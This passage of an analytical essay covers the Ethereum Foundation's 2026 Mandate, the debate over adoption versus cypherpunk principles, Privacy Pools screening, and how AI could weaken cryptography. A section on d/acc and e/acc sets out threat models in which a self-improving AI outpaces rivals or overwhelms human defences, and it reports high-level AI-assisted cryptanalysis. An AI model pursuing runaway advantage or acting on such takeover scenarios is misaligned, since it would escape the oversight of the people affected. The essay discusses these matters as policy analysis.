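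Its ultimate goal is for Ethereum to pass the walkaway test, which means that the network and its core applications should keep working and developing even if the Foundation and today's core developers disappeared. Buterin's 2023 essay set a similar standard for individual applications. The Foundation therefore tries to make itself less necessary, a policy it calls subtraction. It limits itself to critical work that nobody else will reliably do, such as long-term protocol research, and hands a task over once a group that shares its principles can manage it. It concedes that this is difficult. Several earlier attempts to create alternative stewards died out, and elsewhere one organisation came to dominate the rest.

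The evidence links Buterin to these documents more firmly than it links his essay to them. Caversaccio thanks him for reviewing the manifesto, but names Hughes as its inspiration. Buterin sits on the board that issued the Mandate, but the Mandate doesn't mention the essay, and the four CROPS properties are Caversaccio's three plus open source. One passage comes close to d/acc in praising the Mohists, ancient Chinese thinkers who distributed manuals on fortifying cities because they believed that easier defence reduces suffering everywhere. The clearest echo of the essay is Buergel's stated aim to "make Ethereum Cypherpunk". Other changes, such as cheaper transactions, came after the essay but resulted from technical plans already under way.

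### A smaller Foundation

The Mandate came out during a year of upheaval. The dates below come from the Foundation's *Executive Leadership Update* (2026), *The EF's new structure* (2026) and July 2026 board update, and from Bankless' *Hsiao-Wei Wang Departs Ethereum Foundation After Nearly a Decade* (2026) and imToken's *Beyond the Ethereum Foundation* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Tomasz Stańczak announces his resignation as co-executive director, and the board appoints Bastian Aue as interim replacement |
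| 13 March | The board publishes the Mandate |
| 18 June | Hsiao-Wei Wang resigns as co-executive director and board member |
| 22 June | Five former Foundation researchers launch Ethlabs, a non-profit research laboratory |
| 23 June | The Foundation reorganises and parts with 54 people, about 20% of its staff |
| 1 July | Ethereum Institutional, another non-profit, launches and takes on partnership work with institutions |
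| 29 July | Caversaccio joins Buterin, Aya Miyaguchi and Patrick Storchenegger on the board, unpaid and for an initial year |

There is little evidence that Stańczak's exit was the start of a purge, even though he had led the Foundation's outreach to business. He announced it a month before the Mandate appeared, and the headline of DL News' *Ethereum Foundation co-director resigns to focus on AI* gives a different reason. The Foundation says it cut staff partly for financial reasons, to carry out its treasury policy and protect its work from market swings. Four Pillars, a research firm, estimated that the Foundation held only about 0.16% of all ether in June.

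The effect of subtraction also depends on who takes over the Foundation's work. Four Pillars reports that Ethlabs has backing from companies that hold ether as a treasury asset. Those companies profit when ether's price rises, whereas the Foundation refuses to promote short-term price gains. Moving research to Ethlabs makes Ethereum less dependent on the Foundation but may make it more dependent on investors.

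The Mandate also divided the staff. It includes a mock software licence, the "Source Seppuku License", under which people pledge to take their own lives with a sword if they stop sharing their code. Kayleen Fulton, a former team lead, sued the Foundation and Buterin in November 2026. *Ethereum Foundation sued for firing employee who opposed 'suicide pledge'* (Tomlin, 2026) reports her allegation that Aue told employees to commit to the Mandate or the Foundation would assume they had resigned. She says the Foundation dismissed her after she disclosed a cancer diagnosis and helped organise a letter of refusal, which 53 staff members signed. *The Ethereum Foundation is officially a corporate suicide cult* (Gerard, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Buterin's defence that being inoffensive "is not the energy we need right now". The allegations are unproven, but if they are accurate, the Foundation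 denied its own employees the free choice that it wants Ethereum to guarantee to users.

### Whether adoption or principle should come first

The public dispute began within days of the Mandate's release. Kydo, chief of staff at Eigen Labs, which builds on Ethereum, told DL News that the document undid most of the Foundation's recent turn towards real-world use (*Ethereum bulls clash over manifesto '180' that reaffirms cypherpunk ideals*). Other critics named in the article include Dankrad Feist, a former Foundation researcher; Mason Nystrom, an investor at Pantera Capital; and Yuga Cohler, an engineering manager at the exchange Coinbase. By June, Feist was calling for a new organisation aligned with Ethereum, according to Le (2026) in *Ethereum Foundation Co-Executive Director Hsiao-Wei Wang Resigns*.

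A person can share every cypherpunk value and still want adoption to come first, because a network protects only the people who use it. Banks and payment companies are now choosing where to issue stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar), and each issuer makes a chain more useful to the next. Stripe backs a rival chain called Tempo, and Goldman Sachs is among the backers of another, Canton. If chains like these win, most digital money will move through systems that large companies built for their own purposes, and Ethereum's neutrality will protect only a small minority.

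Adoption also helps the cypherpunk aims directly. Private payments hide each user better when more people make them. Ethereum's security depends on deposits of ether, so if the price halves, an attacker needs only half as much money to buy the same amount.

The Foundation answers in the Mandate that "A billion users in a centralized silo is not a success". It argues that Ethereum can win users later but will struggle to recover principles it has given up. Caversaccio told DL News that the mission was to make the individual "unruggable". In crypto slang, developers "rug" users when they run off with their money. Evgeny Gaevoy, head of the trading firm Wintermute, thinks only the Foundation has both the resources and the network effects to achieve the cypherpunk vision. He expects the effort to raise ether's price only in the long term, and only if the vision succeeds.

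The claim about recovery also supports pursuing adoption, because a network that loses its users to a rival may never get them back. The better argument for principles is that Ethereum has little else to offer that its rivals cannot copy. A chain with a few known operators can usually run faster than one that thousands of strangers maintain. If Ethereum gave up its openness to please banks, it would be competing on speed, where it is weakest.

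The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests. The Ethereum Foundation supports adoption that doesn't conflict with its principles, and its new structure keeps a team for institutions. Late in 2026 it announced a website that explains Ethereum to governments. Under the Foundation's working compromise, the "zero option", users who can go through an intermediary should also have a practical way to do without one. A bank could build on Ethereum as long as its customers could leave the bank and still use the network. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how a small non-profit should spend its time, and other organisations can take up the commercial work.

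Critics often point to ether's price. In March 2026, DL News reported that bitcoin had gained about 348% since the bottom of the previous bear market, while ether had gained 130%. A dollar in bitcoin would have grown to $4.48 and a dollar in ether to $2.30, so ether lost roughly half its value relative to bitcoin. This relative decline is a loss for holders and makes the network cheaper to attack than it might have been.

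The gap is weak evidence about the Mandate, though, because it opened before the Foundation published the document, and partly while Stańczak was courting institutions. The price has not collapsed since then, either. Tomlin's report shows ether at $2,251 on 5 November 2026, which values the supply of about 121 million at $272 billion, close to the $280 billion that DL News gave in March. Bitcoin is also an awkward standard for the adoption-first side, since it has no equivalent foundation to court banks and its developers are very reluctant to change it. Ethereum also destroys part of each transaction fee, so lower fees, which are good for users, leave more ether in circulation.

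### Whether high fees caused the drift

Buterin blamed Ethereum's turn towards gambling mainly on high fees, while Narayanan had argued that few people wanted cypherpunk tools. Fees have since fallen far enough to test the two explanations. Ethereum measures computation in gas, which users pay for in gwei, or billionths of an ether. On 5 November 2026, Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Sued by Former Lead Over Firing* (2026) displayed a price of 0.68 gwei per unit of gas, with ether at $2,250. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units of gas, so it cost 21,000 × 0.68 = 14,280 gwei, or about three cents.

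This is a single reading, but it probably doesn't reflect an unusually quiet moment, because ether had dropped about 7% in a day and sharp falls usually bring a rush of trading. Two technical changes help explain the low price. In March 2024 developers gave rollups a cheaper way to post their data, and during 2025 the network raised the capacity of each block from 30 million gas to 60 million.

Cheap transactions have not yet led to an obvious boom in non-financial use. In December 2025 Dan Romero, co-founder of Farcaster, a well-funded social network that registers its accounts on a rollup, said that several years of putting social features first had not worked, and the company turned to its wallet. The Ethereum Name Service, which Buterin had named as the exception in 2023, offers some support for Buterin's view. In early 2026 its developers dropped a plan for their own rollup because the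 main chain had become cheap enough. Lower fees clearly affect where developers build, but these cases don't show that lower fees attract a new audience.

Some of the uses cypherpunks care about most also remain relatively expensive. In the Mandate, the Foundation says that sending individual zero-knowledge proofs to the chain often costs too much. A private withdrawal might plausibly use 400,000 gas, which would have cost about 61 cents at the November price, nineteen times as much as a plain transfer. The Foundation wants the protocol to check many proofs together so that users can share the cost.

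The technologies that encouraged Buterin in 2023 have had mixed success. Rollups are now cheap and common. Nocturne's developers closed their service in 2024, while Railway survives as a wallet for the privacy system Railgun. An upgrade in May 2025 let ordinary accounts use some features of programmable wallets. Light clients have not replaced company servers, and the Foundation acknowledged in March 2026 that most use of Ethereum still passes through partly centralised wallets, servers and exchanges.

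Under its privacy roadmap, the Ethereum Foundation wants to first make privacy the default in the tools people use on top of Ethereum, then build it into the protocol itself. A built-in system could hide each user among far more people than a separate application can. In June 2026 the Foundation still listed protocol-level privacy among its long-term research projects. Nearer-term work is also slipping. In October the Foundation postponed a test of the Glamsterdam upgrade without setting a new date.

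Interest in privacy may nevertheless be growing. Tomlin's report shows the privacy coin Zcash at $1,240 in November 2026, after trading below $100 throughout 2024. But people can buy a coin because they expect its price to rise, without ever making a private payment.

A fair test of Buterin's explanation would count the people who regularly use Ethereum to vote, publish, manage a name or pay privately, before and after fees fell. It would exclude bots and people who only want token rewards. If these uses stay small for several years while fees remain at a few cents and wallets become easy to use, Narayanan's explanation is the better one. If they began growing soon after fees fell, and grew fastest on the networks with the lowest fees, that would favour Buterin's.

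### Whether private payments should screen out criminals

Demand is only part of the problem, because a tool that hides honest users can also hide thieves. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 and said that the service had laundered more than $455 million for North Korean hackers. In 2023 Buterin and four co-authors proposed Privacy Pools as a way to separate the two groups without identifying anyone. A company called 0xbow launched a version on Ethereum in March 2025. It works much like the anonymous voting system at Zuzalu. In simplified form, with every deposit the same size:

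1. A user's device picks a random secret, *s*, and computes its hash, *c* = H(*s*). The user deposits one ether, and the pool adds *c* to a public list of all deposits, *D*. Everyone can see which address paid, but nobody else knows *s*.
2. A screener studies where each deposit came from and publishes a shorter list, *A*, which leaves out those it links to crime.
3. To withdraw, the user picks a fresh address and computes a code, *n* = H(*s*, 1). The device then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the user knows a secret whose hash appears in both *D* and *A*, and that *n* comes from the same secret.
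4. The pool checks the proof and makes sure that nobody has used *n* before. It then sends one ether to the fresh address.

If a pool holds 1,000 deposits and the screener removes 20, an honest user is still hidden among 980, so screening reduces privacy very little. A thief who is not on the approved list can't make the proof. In 0xbow's version, rejected depositors can still withdraw their money, but only publicly and to the address it came from.

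The scheme depends on the quality of its list. A screener may approve stolen money before anyone reports the theft, or reject an innocent person by mistake. A government could also pressure the screener to exclude a protest movement's donors. The original proposal limits any one screener's power by letting users choose among competing lists. That may not be enough, because once most people prove that their money is clean, exchanges may refuse anyone who doesn't, making the voluntary proof compulsory in practice.

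The Foundation takes a firmer position in the Mandate. It wants people to be able to choose what they prove about themselves, but only "on top of a base of freely available, unconditional privacy". It also prefers filters that users choose and can override. A pool that gives privacy only to approved deposits doesn't meet that standard. The same proof would be acceptable as an option in a system that already gave everyone privacy, but such a system would protect the North Korean hackers too. Buterin both co-authored Privacy Pools and sits on the board that issued the Mandate.

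In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction Tornado Cash software that nobody owns or can change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. But courts have convicted two of Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed, and left custody under electronic monitoring in February 2025. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. These cases give developers a strong personal reason to add screening, whatever the Foundation recommends.

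Evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Investigators could measure how much stolen money gets through screened pools, how often screeners reject innocent users, and whether people who decline to prove anything can still use exchanges. If screeners caught most thefts in time, made few mistakes and left users a real choice, the practical case for Privacy Pools would be strong. Those results would not persuade someone who thinks privacy should never depend on a third party's approval. For that person, the decisive question is whether governments will tolerate a widely used system without screening, which will become clear only through further prosecutions or a law that protects developers.

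## Whether decentralised defence can withstand powerful AI

Private payments, anonymous votes and Ethereum's own signatures all depend on an ordinary user being able to keep a secret from an attacker with far more computing power. In d/acc, Buterin hopes for similarly cheap, widely held protection against pandemics, hacking and misinformation. Supporters of e/acc think his caution would hold back progress that nobody can or should stop. Many AI safety researchers worry instead that a sufficiently capable AI would overwhelm whatever defences people had built.

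### The case for not slowing down

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who led work on quantum machine learning at Google X and now runs the computing company Extropic, started e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* presents e/acc as a counterforce to people who want economies to shrink or who expect AI to end in disaster.

Verdon argues partly from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and another pseudonymous writer hold that nature favours systems that are good at capturing usable energy, and that life, markets and civilisations are successive examples. On this view, a society that restrains its technology will lose ground to one that doesn't. Verdon also makes the political argument that slowing AI down would require the power to police the world's computers, and he considers that power more dangerous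 than AI.

Even if energy-hungry systems tend to spread, the argument from physics doesn't show that people should welcome them. By the same logic, an AI that captured energy better than humans could replace them. The political argument is harder to dismiss, and Buterin accepts much of it. He told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide pause would probably require something close to a global government, and that factions would then fight to use its powers for other ends.

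Verdon and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a podcast from a16z crypto, the crypto arm of Marc Andreessen's investment firm. According to the programme notes for *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration at all. Both men fear concentrated power and believe in open source, and they also discussed open hardware and AI that runs on the user's own machine. They disagree over whether the world should ever slow its most powerful AI systems, as Buterin's soft pause would.

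If nobody slows the leaders, freedom depends on rivals staying close enough to check one another. Buterin's experience with Prysm had already made him doubt that they would, and in the interview he explained how a small lead could grow. Suppose one AI has a capability of 1.1 and another has 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the first keeps its 10% lead forever. But a more capable AI may also be better at improving itself. If growth follows the square of capability, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*², then an AI that starts at *x*₀ reaches *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*) at time *t*. The two AIs reach about 2.4 and 2 at *t* = 0.5, and 110 and 10 at *t* = 0.9, when the first is 11 times as capable as the second.

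The equation only illustrates Buterin's point, and nobody knows which curve AI will follow. Open source would help the developer who is behind catch up, but only while the leader keeps publishing. A leader on the steeper curve has a strong incentive to stop.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, said an e/acc supporter might also complain that opponents of any new technology could use d/acc to argue that engineers should always be working on something else. Buterin thought this fair, and added that accelerationists could abuse the idea too, by calling whatever they were building "defensive". He had seen this in Ethereum, where his essays produced perhaps a 10% change in behaviour and a 90% change in how people described what they were already doing.

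### Whether defence can come too late

In Buterin's favourite successes, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, people noticed the damage and then repaired it. Safety critics object that a superintelligent AI might not leave anyone able to make the repair. They also doubt that spreading capability helps, because a model that finds security weaknesses for a hospital will also find them for a blackmailer, who needs only one that the hospital missed. Nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

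One of these critics, Wei Dai, comes from Buterin's own tradition. He was a member of the Cypherpunks list, Satoshi Nakamoto cited his 1998 design for digital money, and Ethereum's smallest unit of currency, the wei, is named after him. As Wiblin summarised Dai's argument, AI will speed up research in every field at once, and a single field that favours attackers could be enough to cause extinction. If 20 fields each had an independent 95% chance of favouring the defender, the chance that all of them did would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

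Dai also expected AI to work against decentralisation itself. Large companies become inefficient because their employees have conflicting aims and struggle to coordinate. Copies of one AI would not have that problem, so a single owner could run a far larger share of the economy.

Buterin told Wiblin that an attacker's advantage in one domain "isn't a failure condition", because strong defences elsewhere can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, yet he doubts that warfare as a whole favours the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago. This is a good answer where losses are limited and the other defences have time to work, but it doesn't address Dai's case, in which the first loss is final. Buterin came close to conceding this when he said that the most advanced technology possible might be reasonably favourable to defenders, but that sudden jumps on the way there could still be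 disastrous. He was open to slowing down particular sectors if necessary.

Buterin imagined a pandemic that kills 45% of the people it infects, with each patient infecting 18 others, and thought that cleaner indoor air might at least halve that number. Starting from one case, the fifth round of infection would produce about 1.9 million new cases if each patient infected 18 people, and about 59,000 if each infected nine. Halving transmission would therefore slow the outbreak and give people valuable time to respond, but it would keep growing until vaccines and other measures cut transmission by another factor of nine.

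Wiblin pointed out another weakness, which is that nobody can rewrite the human body or mind the way developers can rewrite software almost as soon as someone finds a flaw in it. Buterin proposed placing protective machines between people and the threat. Rabby, an Ethereum wallet he uses, simulates a transaction before the user signs it and warns about unfamiliar recipients. He wants AI assistants to do the same for everything people meet online, and he wants the companies that make them to depend on keeping users satisfied over the long term.

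In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives a reason to doubt that such tools would leave ordinary people in charge. He observes that anyone may in principle modify an open-source browser, but hardly anyone can in practice. The more people depend on technology, the more power its makers have over them, even if the code is public.

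Nielsen admires the essay and calls d/acc sensible if the world is fundamentally friendly. His main concern is "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. Societies usually respond more strongly as a threat gets worse, but this takes time and works only when there are few enough culprits to manage. If such recipes exist, Nielsen thinks the only workable protection is for nobody to discover them. This is a particular problem for the cypherpunk part of d/acc, because open publication would spread a recipe as efficiently as a vaccine design. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist, and searching for them would be dangerous.

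He also asks who would pay. Safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. He says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Buterin acknowledged that funding was one of the two objections he heard most, and his later liability proposal partly answers it.

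The other common objection was that powerful AI might arrive before the defences were ready. Buterin replied in a 2024 interview that his estimates of its arrival ranged from five years to 500, and that people who want a pause to gain time still need something to do with that time. He also said he had lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 10% to 8 or 9%, partly because progress had seemed slower over the previous year than in the year before. AI has since advanced quickly enough to weaken that reason.

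### Whether cryptography still favours the defender

Buterin expects AI to help defenders in computer security. If an extremely good bug-finder were free to everyone, developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers who ran it afterwards would find nothing left. This reasoning works best for programming mistakes, which a developer can fix without changing what the program does. A flaw in the mathematics of a cipher is worse, because every correct program that uses the cipher has it too.

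Cryptographers say a system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2*ⁿ* steps. Each extra bit therefore doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the user's. But nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key cryptography are hard to solve, and a new method of attack can reduce a system's security by many bits at once.

AI systems have begun to find such methods. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Halving a system's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of steps needed to break it to its square root, from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK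 had survived two years of expert review, which suggests that human scrutiny is a weaker guarantee than it seemed. But the flaw was found before anyone had deployed HAWK, which is when public review is supposed to catch flaws, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

The results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 are more evenly balanced. They concern lattice cryptography, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), one of the four papers describes an attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means it slows down only gradually as the problem grows. Longer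 keys therefore add much less security against it than against an exponential attack. For example, if an attack takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)² steps in *n* dimensions, going from 512 dimensions to 1,024 raises the work from 2⁸¹ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, while an attack that takes 2*ⁿ* steps would go from 2⁵¹² to 2¹⁰²⁴.

A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant systems. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

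A computer has verified every step of the proofs in these papers, so defenders no longer have to trust that a human reviewer caught every error in a long security argument. However, such arguments usually show only that anyone who breaks the system could also solve some underlying problem. They do not establish whether a future AI will solve that problem.

### A warning based on rumour

Buterin had already said in October 2026 that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). He thought AI was unlikely to break existing algorithms completely. Instead, he said, some systems may need longer keys, which would reduce performance (EconoTimes, *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*).

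On 6 December Buterin went further, writing that BLS12-381, the elliptic curve behind the keys Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks, was "no longer comfortably safe" and "maybe within nation-state reach". A private key is a secret number, and the public key is a point on the curve computed from it. Recovering the number from the point should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Anyone who could do so in practice could sign in a validator's name, and with enough stolen keys could make the network finalise a false record.

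Buterin had no published attack to cite. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*, reports that he relied on informal networks of people who knew of undisclosed findings at Anthropic and OpenAI and who, in his experience, had been early and right before. Ian Miers, a co-inventor of Zcash, said the warning matched what he was hearing, but only third-hand, so his account may not be independent confirmation. Britain's cybersecurity agency provided firmer evidence that week when it confirmed that there were unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, separate from the lattice papers. US officials urged a faster switch to new systems but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

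On the same day, the Ethereum Foundation warned about another curve, BN254, which Tornado Cash and other privacy applications use for their zero-knowledge proofs. An attacker who broke it could forge proof of a deposit and withdraw other people's money, although past users would stay anonymous. Users withdrew more than 5,000 ether (about $7.4 million) from Tornado Cash's two largest pools within about three hours. Abrams (2026) also reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the Foundation considers the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe, which is a more reassuring message than Buterin's.

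Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, complained that the Foundation had named "no attack, no cost, no security level". Buterin had estimated BN254's security at about 78 bits. Earlier estimates were closer to 100, and a loss of 22 bits would reduce the computation needed for an attack by a factor of 2²², or about four million. Guillemet traced the lower figure to CurveSmash, a public challenge site that had not accepted any of the submitted attacks and whose scores ignored the enormous memory the attacks would need. He still thought warning users was legitimate.

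Ethereum plans to defend its signatures by building them from hash functions, which have far less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. In the simplest hash-based signature, the signer picks two random secrets for each of the 256 bits in a message's fingerprint and publishes the hashes of all 512. To sign, the signer reveals one secret from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. A forger would have to reverse the hash function to find the others. At 32 bytes per secret, the signature takes up 8,192 bytes, about 85 times the size of a validator's current 96-byte signature, and each set of secrets can safely sign only one message. Modern versions are much smaller and reusable, but they still take more space than current signatures, and validators can't merge thousands of them into one as easily.

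Buterin supported this plan in October but left open the use of lattice-based cryptography later, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*. The Foundation is now moving resources to the plan from other work. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* notes that developers have not chosen a replacement scheme or set a deadline.

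Switching to hash functions would protect signatures and many zero-knowledge proofs, but not everything the cypherpunks wanted. Nobody knows an efficient way to build public-key encryption from hash functions alone, so private messages would still depend on lattices or some other structured problem. New keys also cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded years ago. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's software, which helped it escape US sanctions, but this also means that nobody can repair a flaw in it, and users' only option would be to leave.

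### Anonymity without a broken cipher

AI can also expose people whose cryptography is sound. In July 2026, AI-assisted analysis identified Buterin as the source of an anonymous contribution to an Ethereum proposal. Analysts usually identify an anonymous writer by comparing the text with signed work by several candidates and looking for the closest match in habits such as vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length. Encryption does not prevent this, because the published text is readable by anyone.

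Buterin is unusually easy to identify from his writing because he has published a great deal under his own name and few people write Ethereum proposals. One correct identification also doesn't show how often the same method would name the wrong person. A proper test would use many anonymous texts whose authors the testers knew, including some by people who were not among the candidates. Writers can defend themselves by having an AI model on their own computer rephrase a text, but that doesn't protect what they have already published.

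### What AI companies should disclose

The December confusion arose because a few companies knew things about everyone's security that nobody else could check. Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, reports that Ethereum had sped up its move to new cryptography without setting a date. The same outlet, Observatorio Blockchain, reported that Buterin had demanded that AI companies specify which cryptography is at risk. His demand fits his long-standing objection to small groups with opaque power. It is also practical, because engineers who do not know which system is weak may replace the wrong one first.

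Publishing the full method would be reckless while billions of dollars still depend on the weak system. A company could name the affected systems and say roughly how much an attack would cost, but withhold the method until users had moved. It could prove its claim without revealing the method by recovering the private key to a public challenge that nobody else could solve. Attackers would still learn where to look, and a decentralised network needs a longer warning than a company that can update its own servers overnight.

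Once the findings are public, cryptographers can work out how much computation each attack takes and how quickly that amount rises with longer keys. If moderately longer keys or hash-based signatures restore the old security margin, and AI systems with much larger budgets then fail to reduce it for several years, cryptography still favours the defender. Buterin's position would be hard to defend if AI kept finding attacks that longer keys barely slowed, or found a practical attack on the hash functions. The speed of repair matters just as much. If Ethereum needs three years to replace a signature scheme and AI systems find a serious new weakness every year, its users will be exposed most of the time, even if every weakness can be fixed.
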